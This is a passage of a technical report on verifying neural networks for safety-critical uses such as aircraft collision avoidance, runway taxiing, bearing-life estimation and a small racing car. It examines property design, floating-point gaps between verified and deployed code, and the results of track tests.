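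The team sorted the possible situations into three groups. In the first, the defending aircraft can choose any acceleration now and still be sure of escaping later. In the second, which the team calls critical, only some accelerations guarantee an escape. In the third, none do. The property is that in every critical situation the network picks an acceleration that keeps an escape available. There is a proof that if a flight starts with an escape available and this property holds, the aircraft never collide.

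The network did badly on this property. The researchers divided the game into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000 were critical, meaning that the network's choice mattered there. They proved only 21,400 of the critical cells safe (about 12 per cent), and more than 90 per cent of the rest contained a counterexample. Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cell, so most random tests would have missed these situations.

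### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The best-known properties in the field, which concern ACAS Xu, are less closely tied to their hazard. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to replace the equipment now on airliners. It advises turns to the left or right. Its developers computed a table in advance that scores the five possible pieces of advice for each of 120 million combinations of seven measurements. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Pruning reduces it to about two gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified avionics.

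In 2016 *Policy Compression* proposed training a neural network to approximate the table. A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they take up less than three megabytes. Each network scores every possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

The hazard is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, defined ten properties for the networks. None of them covers the distance between the aircraft after the advice. Five are shown here with the original results.

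| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved for 1 network, broken for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching | Advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
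| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout on the one network tested |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Broken for the one network tested |

Violating a property is not always dangerous. After property 2 failed on 35 networks, the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a real defect, a disagreement with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

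Property 3, the "clear of conflict" example from the start of this report, holds but does little to prevent a collision. It applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, with the drone moving at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960, so they will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the network can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision is already unavoidable. A network that broke the property would clearly be faulty, but a network can satisfy it and still give its first warning far too late.

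The property also covers only about one part in 40 million of the full input domain, calculated by multiplying the fractions it covers of the five input ranges. Property 7 covers the whole domain, but for only one of the 45 networks.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues criticise property 1 for a different reason. Its limit of 1,500 reflects how the designers scaled the scores, but an operator cares about which advice the network selects. Their paper also shows how easily a property can be miscopied. Its table of the ten properties lists "strong right" as the required advice for property 9, while *Reluplex* and the paper's own text have "strong left".

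### Whether the aircraft stay apart

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues stated the hazard directly as a closed-loop property, requiring that the aircraft never come within the near-collision distance. They chose ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. The drone's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, proved the property for all ten encounters. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter on average, and nnenum took under three minutes.

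These proofs are much more informative about collisions than the open-loop ones, but they cover few situations. Each encounter has a single speed and heading for each aircraft, and the intruder flies straight. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are used. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend to cover every possible encounter.

Bak and Tran tried to cover the full range of speeds and angles, including encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends towards the other. They made the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network reads them, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. Starting from every possible near collision, the program works backwards one second at a time, running the network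 to find which earlier situations could have led there. If it reaches a situation where the aircraft were still out of range, it has found a sequence of events that ends in a near collision.

The check usually found a near collision in the rounded system within a minute. When the researchers replayed these encounters without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the network turned the drone back into that path. When the researchers limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system.

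This does not contradict the ten earlier proofs, which cover different starting conditions, but it shows that a reader can infer little from them about the rest of the domain. In *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have since proposed a series of closed-loop problems that progress from small uncertainties to the full range.

Random simulation was a poor substitute. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number developers had used in an earlier evaluation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

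No collision-avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision. The earlier evaluation therefore compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. But a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions, as in the encounter where the network turned the drone back. Proving a closed-loop property can rule out such collisions if the property specifies what the intruder may do. Someone then has to check that real traffic stays within those limits.

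Open-loop properties can also be stricter than the hazard requires. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) found that networks for a related system were not always locally robust, but its closed-loop analysis showed that the aircraft would not collide in the model used. Requiring local robustness everywhere would have ruled out these networks.

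### Tables or networks in service

All these results concern early prototype networks, and the evidence suggests that equipment built to the ACAS Xu standard uses tables instead. In 2016 the committee responsible for the ACAS X standards discussed how to control and distribute a master copy of the tables, according to a meeting summary from RTCA (2020), the US standards body. The ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, was on the committee's agenda for approval in September 2020 (RTCA, 2021). A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes the ACAS X table as "pre-encoded and loaded into the avionics". *Detect and Avoid function for UAVs using ACAS Xu for Non-Cooperative Targets* (2025) describes a system that follows the ACAS Xu standards and chooses manoeuvres from precomputed tables.

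The International Federation of Airworthiness says that modern implementations compress the table with neural networks. That is true of research versions, but the standards committee's records and the engineers' descriptions don't support it for equipment in service. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* treats the replacement as an open problem, asking how to compress the tables while keeping the system safe and certifiable. Pagetti describes a hybrid design with a backup for situations in which the networks don't reproduce the table well. (Boeing has flown a collision-avoidance network, which the section on flight tests covers.)

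The benchmark's prototype networks also take different inputs from ACAS X, the system they imitate. Because sensors are imprecise, ACAS X uses its table with a probability distribution over where the aircraft might be, while the networks receive one exact position and speed. A proof about the networks does not cover the table or the part of ACAS X that handles uncertainty.

### What a limit on pixel changes leaves out

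With camera images, even specifying the input set is hard. The usual choice comes from local robustness and lets each pixel change by at most ε. Glare can turn a dark pixel white, a change of nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the main experiments in König's study allowed changes of at most 0.012. Rain changes many pixels at once in a pattern that depends on the light and the drops. A worn runway line changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

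Raising ε until the set includes glare doesn't work, because the set then also includes images with nothing left to recognise. At ε = 0.5, the set around every photograph includes a plain grey image, since any pixel value can reach 0.5 with a change of at most 0.5. The network gives the grey image only one label, so it cannot be robust around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

Small sets have the opposite problem of leaving out real inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured this on handwritten digits and found that sets around the training images covered none of the test images. New handwriting often differs from every training image by more than the change needed to fool the network, so no robustness property that holds around a training image could cover it.

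The researchers instead define the input set by the network's internal activity. They look for neurons that are on, or off, for nearly all training images of a digit, then prove that any input producing the same pattern receives that digit's label. These sets covered up to 84 per cent of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) finds that patterns involving fewer neurons can cover even more.

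This improves coverage but weakens the link to the hazard. An engineer can't tell from a list of neurons whether the set includes a wet road. The proof also shows only that the network will give a certain label, not that the label is right. With one setting, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern for their own digit, but in 24 cases an image followed another digit's pattern. Proving the property for those patterns would guarantee that the network mislabels those images.

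### Attaching an image generator to TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a Boeing research network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to keep an aircraft near the centre of a runway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (p) and its heading error (θ), and a fixed formula converts these into a steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ. The hazard is leaving the runway, which is easy to express in terms of p, but it is hard to describe every image the camera might capture at each position.

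In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to draw those images. This generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers for other variations, such as the position of the centreline's dashes, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The team connected its output to TaxiNet's input, so the combined network had four inputs instead of TaxiNet's 128.

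They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all the images the generator could produce there. They then used equations for the aircraft's motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the process from those cells.

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading is not too far off. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards.

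Both guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. The team trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. Nothing in the method would make the generator produce rain, glare or a worn line if its training images contain none. The original camera images were also much richer than the generated ones. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and that the team replaced its first generator with a smaller one to make the analysis easier.

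To check coverage, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. They reported what share of the training images had a match within a given distance. The check was useful for comparing generators. For example, one candidate that produced only the gaps between the centreline dashes scored worse than the generator they chose.

A good score on the training images doesn't show that the generator covers real ones. The check used the same simulated stretch of runway, so it could not have revealed weather that the generator doesn't cover. Even when a generated image closely matches a real one, the real image is outside the proved set unless the proof allows for the remaining difference. The paper suggests adding small pixel changes to the generated images in future work, which would help cover that difference.

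The team also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, after early verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. They report that this had little effect on the coverage score. The correction was reasonable, but a reviewer should look closely at any change that shrinks the input set after a first attempt at a proof. The property is easier to prove when the generator's images are less varied, so a successful proof is not evidence that the generator is good.

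### From stable estimates to properties in ForMuLA

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA, which published its report in April 2023. They worked on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, and the hazard is that they leave a worn bearing in service because the estimate is too high.

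One requirement for such a network is that its estimates be stable: a small change in the sensor readings should not cause a large change in the answer. This is too vague for a verifier. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows how to make such a requirement exact. For a reading X, engineers choose a set Ω of nearby readings and a lower limit l and upper limit u for the output. For each reading Z in Ω, they calculate

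g(Z) = max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z))

where f(Z) is the network's estimate. The property holds if g(Z) is never above zero. For example, if the network estimates 100 hours for X, the engineers might allow every reading to change by 5 per cent and require an estimate between 90 and 110 hours. An estimate of 113 gives g = 3, which breaks the property.

The project also checked monotonicity, which here means that worse signs of damage should never raise the estimated life (Cofer, 2023). But robustness and monotonicity together don't ensure a sensible estimate. A network that estimated 500 hours for every bearing, including one about to fail, would satisfy both.

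Engineers can exclude that with an if-then property, which ties a range of readings to a range of estimates. They might require that if vibration is above a certain level, the estimate is at most 50 hours. This kind of property matches the hazard most closely, but writing it requires knowing how long such bearings last. That number has to come from tests or service records, because the verifier can't supply it.

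EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against some of the agency's certification objectives. It does not recommend particular tools, and it concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models and more inputs. The project is good evidence that engineers can translate this kind of requirement into formal properties, but it did not test whether those properties would have prevented bearing failures in service.

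### How to review a property

A reviewer can start by writing the hazard next to the property and filling in the steps between them. Each step needs a proof, a measurement or a named assumption. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, the steps would be that the network advises a turn, the drone turns, and the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart. A simple calculation of time and distance shows that the last step fails. If the reviewer can't explain how breaking the property would lead to harm, or how satisfying it would prevent harm, the property may still help find bugs but shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

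The condition on the output also has to be strict enough, because any network would satisfy a property that allowed every output. For this reason, *AutoSpec* (2024), which generates properties from data, looks for narrow output ranges. It also scores the properties on how much of the data they cover and how well they agree with the correct answers.

The reviewer should then measure what share of inputs recorded from the real system the proof covers, preferably using recordings that weren't used to write the property or train an image generator. For a network with a few numerical inputs, a short program can check whether each recorded input lies inside the proved set. For images, the reviewer can search for a matching image within the permitted pixel change, and should count the recording as uncovered if there is none.

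A single coverage percentage can be misleading. Suppose an operator has recorded 10,000 encounters between aircraft, and 9,900 of them stay inside the proved set throughout, giving 99 per cent coverage. If 80 of the 100 closest encounters leave the set, coverage is only 20 per cent where the proof matters most. The reviewer should therefore report coverage separately for close encounters and for conditions such as rain or low sun. Counting whole encounters is also better than counting individual readings, since a long, uneventful flight can supply thousands of nearly identical inputs.

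Finally, the reviewer should replay real incidents and near misses, including those involving older equipment, and check whether the property would have been broken before the harm occurred. The encounter in which the network turned the drone back into another aircraft's path can be used in place of a real incident. *Reluplex* proved properties 1 to 4, where they held, only for drones flying at 980 feet per second or faster. It proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 only for aircraft with almost exactly opposite headings. None of these conditions covers a slow drone with a faster aircraft coming up behind it, so the near collision could still happen even if all of those proofs were correct.

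If an incident's inputs were inside the proved set and the outputs met the condition throughout, the property was not enough to prevent the hazard. If the inputs were outside the set, the proof did not cover the incident. If the inputs were inside the set but the network's recorded output broke the condition, the record contradicts the proof, so either the verifier was wrong or the deployed program did not compute the function the verifier checked.

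## Checking the program that actually runs

As the braking example showed, rounding can make a running program differ from the function a verifier checked. Most verifiers model arithmetic on exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for this and other mismatches between the verified file and the running software.

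### Why the order of a sum matters

Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), but just above that it can store only even ones. If a program adds 1 to 2^53, the processor rounds the result back down to 2^53. Working from left to right in double precision:

- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic both answers are 1. Single precision, the 32-bit format that most neural networks use, has the same problem starting at 2^24, or about 17 million.

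A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits this sum among many units that work in parallel, then combines their partial results. How it splits the sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, doesn't record the order of the additions. The software that runs an ONNX file may also merge neighbouring layers or switch between algorithms for the same layer.

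### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program could produce.

To define the second kind, they describe the environment E in which the network runs, including its number format, hardware, libraries and possible orders of operations. For an input x, r(x, E) is the set of all outputs the program might return, since the order can vary from run to run. Each output lists the score of the expected label minus the score of every other label, so a negative number means a mistake. In the deployed verification problem, the verifier has to prove that

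z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E), for every x in the input set that the computer can store.

The usual problem has one exact output, f(x), in place of the set r(x, E).

Careful verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations. When they use interval arithmetic, they round each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval contains the exact answer and any floating-point answer computed in the same order. It may miss answers computed in a different order.

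For example, a verifier might compute 1 + 1 + 2^53 from left to right. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2^53 + 2. A program that adds the same numbers starting with 2^53 rounds away each 1 and returns 2^53, which is outside the interval. Methods that carry linear expressions through the network have the same weakness, because they also add numbers in some order.

A verifier could get a safe lower bound by adding the numbers in the order that gives the smallest result, but there is no simple rule for finding that order. Adding the largest numbers first, for instance, doesn't always work. The researchers suspect that finding the order is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier.

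### What the verifiers missed

To test existing tools, the team altered a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each altered version behaves normally in some computing environments and mislabels almost every image in others. Some respond to the number format and others to the order of addition. On the same GPU, with the same library, one version labelled 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten at a time.

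The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. The verifiers included MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on. A practically sound tool would not have reported any of the altered networks as robust.

| What triggers the fault | Tested environments that triggered it | Configurations that detected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format | The chosen format, 32-bit or 64-bit | 0 of 10 |
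| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, since those tools happened to use wider intervals or a different order. The hardest version never misbehaved in their tests, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because nobody can easily list every order a complex system might use.

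### How far this applies to ordinary networks

These networks show what someone who controls the weights could hide from a verifier, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both kinds of network.

The test used a certifier, a program that proves local robustness with a quick calculation. For each rival label, the certifier computes the margin m, which is the winning label's score minus the rival's. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If m is greater than L × ε for every rival, no input change up to ε can alter the label. The limit ε applies to the total distance between two images, not the change in each pixel. The certifier does its own arithmetic exactly and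 has a formal proof of correctness, but it assumes that the network's arithmetic is also exact.

For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray searched within ε of every certified test image for an image that the running network labelled differently, and found none. Murray then altered the networks in a way that has almost no effect in exact arithmetic but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 per cent before, but the search disproved 24 of its 9,549 certificates, or 0.25 per cent. It disproved 2.5 per cent for the clothing classifier and 7.9 per cent for the classifier of small colour photographs. The search did not try every possible image, so these figures are minimums, and the ordinary networks could also have false certificates.

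Rounding can invalidate a proof only if the error is larger than the proof's slack, the margin by which the property holds. Murray found false certificates for the ordinary networks, but only for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 used in practice for these networks. With 16-bit numbers, which some accelerators use to save time and memory, false certificates appeared for values of ε thousands of times larger, up to about 0.009.

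The braking network from the start of this report shows how to leave room for rounding error. The proof with two slices reached only the required 0.1, which left no margin. Twenty slices give 0.19, and the extra 0.09 is far larger than any rounding error in such a small calculation. An engineer can therefore use the verifier to prove a stricter property than the system needs, and report the difference.

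Some properties leave no margin for rounding error. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, divides x by 1 + |x|, and in exact arithmetic its output always rises with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the output of the 32-bit version falls. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. This breaks monotonicity, one of the properties that the ForMuLA project on bearings checked. A drop that small would be harmless in a bearing estimate, and the engineers could allow for it by writing a small tolerance into the property.

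Manino and colleagues also tested ordinary networks from VNN-COMP. They converted two of its benchmarks into C, a programming language common in embedded systems, and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They checked only violations, so we can't tell from this test how many "proved" results would fail in the C version.

Rounding is probably a minor risk for an operator who trained the network, runs it in 32-bit arithmetic and has a proof with measured slack. It deserves much more attention if the weights come from an untrusted supplier, the hardware uses 16-bit numbers or the property only just holds. Other differences between the tested and deployed systems can matter much more. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy in whole image-recognition systems, including the effects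 of camera noise and image-processing software.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Murray's remedy is to subtract the largest possible rounding error from the margin. The certifier then requires

m − L × ε − (E1 + E2) > 0

where E1 limits the error at the image itself and E2 limits it at any other image within ε. The certifier doesn't need to find the worst order of addition, because a standard formula limits the error for every order. For a sum of 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 0.006 per cent of the total of their absolute values. In the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the formula allows an error of about 6, which easily covers both possible answers.

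The method rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had disproved, and it takes milliseconds per image on a laptop. But it also rejects some true certificates. The share of test images certified fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent for digits, from 83.7 to 82.2 per cent for clothing, and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent for colour photographs. If engineers run each image in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measure the actual error, the figure for photographs rises to 33.0 per cent.

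The method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. It assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it doesn't cover processors that combine several operations into one. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, but only for sums computed in sequence. The argument for other orders of summation relies on a textbook result. The certifier is an unverified Python program.

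### Changing the arithmetic or fixing the order

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of equal steps. With steps of 0.01, the subtraction in the braking example, 0.5 − 0.4, becomes 50 − 40 = 10 steps, or exactly 0.1. Addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as the totals stay within range. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error is at most half a step if the program rounds to the nearest step. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification.

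Engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit integers. The coarse steps between values can make the network less accurate. The converted network is also a new function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying such networks requires different methods from those in mainstream tools like α,β-CROWN.

Operators can also keep floating-point numbers but fix the processor, the libraries and the order of operations. Interval arithmetic is then sound in practice if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Operators lose some of the speed of parallel hardware, and a new library version or processor may require a new proof. PyTorch and Keras, two common toolkits for building networks, have settings that fix the choice of algorithm. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the software that runs ONNX files had no such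 setting in 2025.

### Verifying the code itself

Engineers can also skip the mathematical model and verify the program's source code. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can analyse floating-point arithmetic in C, including rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs that range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program had a known correct answer, and 450 of the 912 properties were true. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools on average gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent.

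| Kind of program | Number | Average correct | Average wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions, such as ReLU | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as cosine | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Controllers from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability estimators from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

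CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. It was the only tool to solve any of the VNN-COMP controllers, deciding 80 of 296. ESBMC got 162 programs right and none wrong. The researchers help to develop ESBMC, but they tested the public version without changing it. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't hide a fault. Only PeSCo produced false proofs, with ten.

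Many of the wrong answers came from programs that call C's standard math library. The C language does not specify exactly how functions such as cosine should round, so a verifier has to make assumptions about them. When the team supplied the source code of one real library, almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared, but the same change led two other tools, CPAChecker and PeSCo, to give more wrong answers than right ones on these programs.

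The tools have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs and gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none. Verifying the code is realistic for single layers and very small controllers, but not yet for networks that process camera images. A successful proof covers only the C source code, not the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it.

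### Where bugs remained in verified software

Compilers have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and translated others incorrectly without warning.

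One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The team found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions that the processor could not represent. The next program in the chain caught these instructions.

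The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, although they found them in the middle part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had turned up no wrong code from the latest development version. These results are strong evidence for the proof, but they provide little evidence about how CompCert would translate a neural network, because Csmith did not generate floating-point code.

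The study of three verified distributed systems described earlier found a similar pattern, with all 16 bugs outside the proved protocols. The bugs were in the specifications, verification tools and connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues note typically came to only a few hundred lines. One system, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, so a duplicate message could overwrite a newer value with an old one. Two bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs. The researchers then built a testing kit that focuses on these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They also found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs, which suggests that the proofs had prevented real errors.

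Both studies looked for bugs through testing and code review, so they don't show how often verified software fails in service. But they suggest testing a verified neural network hardest in the code that resizes images and scales sensor readings, the file converter, and the code that turns scores into commands. The comparison also understates the risk for neural networks, because the proofs in these studies covered code that computers run, whereas most network proofs cover an idealised function.

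### What to record

An investigator may need to match a proof to a running program years after the verification. The list below draws largely on the sources of variation that Cordeiro and colleagues identify.

| What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the trained network, the file the verifier read and the file in service | Reveals a wrong or altered file |
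| The conversion tool, its version and its settings | Links files that have different hashes because they are in different formats |
| The code that prepares inputs and interprets outputs | The verifier usually checks neither |
| The number format of the weights, inputs and running sums | A proof for 32-bit arithmetic does not cover 16-bit arithmetic |
| The processor, driver, compiler and library versions | Each can change the rounding or the order of operations |
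| The number of inputs processed together, the number of threads, and the settings for merging layers and choosing algorithms | These can change the result on the same machine |
| The verifier's version, the exact property, the arithmetic it assumed and the slack | Shows how large a difference the proof can tolerate |

The record should include small settings too. Murray had to avoid running the test networks in TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit, because its 32-bit software replaces the smallest numbers with zero. This breaks the rounding rules that the main theory relies on.

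Before deployment, the engineer should run a stored set of inputs through both the verified file and the complete deployed program, and record the largest difference in the outputs. The set should include inputs where the property barely holds. Suppose the proof for the braking network has a slack of 0.09. A difference of 0.000001 would be consistent with rounding, while a difference of 0.05 would suggest a mistake in the conversion or the input scaling, even though it is within the slack. The comparison covers only a sample of possible inputs, so it can't replace a proof about rounding, but it is easy to repeat after every software update.

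In service, the system should log each raw sensor reading, the prepared input the network received, the network's output and the hash of the network file. If the prepared input doesn't match what the approved code produces from the raw reading, the fault lies in the preparation. If the prepared input is correct but the verified file gives a clearly different output from the one logged, the investigator should look at the conversion, the hardware and the arithmetic.

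## Checking the model of the environment with track tests

Even if the running program matches the verified network exactly, a closed-loop proof also relies on equations for the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. The most direct way to check those equations is to run the controller on a real vehicle in the place they describe. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead a tester. A simulator that is more benign than reality creates false confidence by missing failures that the real system has. A simulator can also create false alarms by producing failures that never occur in reality.

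Two studies are especially useful here because they applied formal methods to a model, then ran tests with a physical vehicle and published the outcome of every run. One proved that a small racing car would stay clear of a hallway's walls, then tested it there. The other searched a simulated street for dangerous situations and staged some of them for a full-size self-driving car.

### A proof about a racing car

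In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) worked with the F1/10, a racing car one-tenth the size of a real one. It had to drive through hallways with right-angled turns. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the controllers in the track tests used only 21. The throttle was constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, so the network only had to steer.

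The team trained 12 of these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It trained six with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a variant designed to train more stably. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and output a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees ten times a second.

Both the training and the proof used a model with two parts. The first calculates how speed and steering change the car's position and heading, and assumes that the car doesn't slip sideways. The second calculates what the LiDAR should read from any position. If a wall is at distance d, and a ray points at an angle φ away from the shortest line to the wall, the reading is

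d / cos φ

When the car is in the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, each wall is 0.75 metres away. Turning the car so that φ changes from 10 to 11 degrees alters the reading by less than 3 millimetres, but a change from 80 to 81 degrees alters it by almost half a metre. A small uncertainty about the car's heading can therefore cause a large uncertainty about the network's input.

The team used the verifier Verisig to check whether a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway would drive for seven seconds, long enough to round a corner, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. To keep the overestimates small, they cut the starting range into slices at most half a centimetre wide. Each slice took between one and two and a half hours on average.

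Verisig proved the property for seven of the 12 controllers. It ran out of time on four, even with slices a millimetre wide, and crashed on the remaining one. With 41 rays it finished 98 of 100 slices for the smaller network, and with 61 rays it failed altogether. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. The LiDAR model was much harder, because a ray pointing near a corner might hit either of two walls. The verifier has to follow both possibilities, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

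### What happened in the real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but it also had reflective surfaces. Ivanov and colleagues first covered most of these and drove each controller ten times. They then uncovered the surfaces and repeated the test. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
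| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, property proved | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, property proved | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |

The LiDAR caused the extra crashes. When a surface reflects a ray away, no signal returns and the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. In the network's input, several missing rays near a corner can look like an opening in the wall. Covering the reflective surfaces did not remove every fault, and the team published one faulty scan from the covered hallway that led to a crash.

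A controller with a safety proof cannot crash in the model. On the track, the seven controllers with proofs crashed six times in 70 runs with the surfaces covered and 23 times with them uncovered. Unless the verifier or the car's software was at fault, at least one of the proof's assumptions failed in each crash. The theorem also ruled out coming within 0.3 metres of a wall, so a car that came closer without touching it would have contradicted the proof, but the track test would have counted the run as safe.

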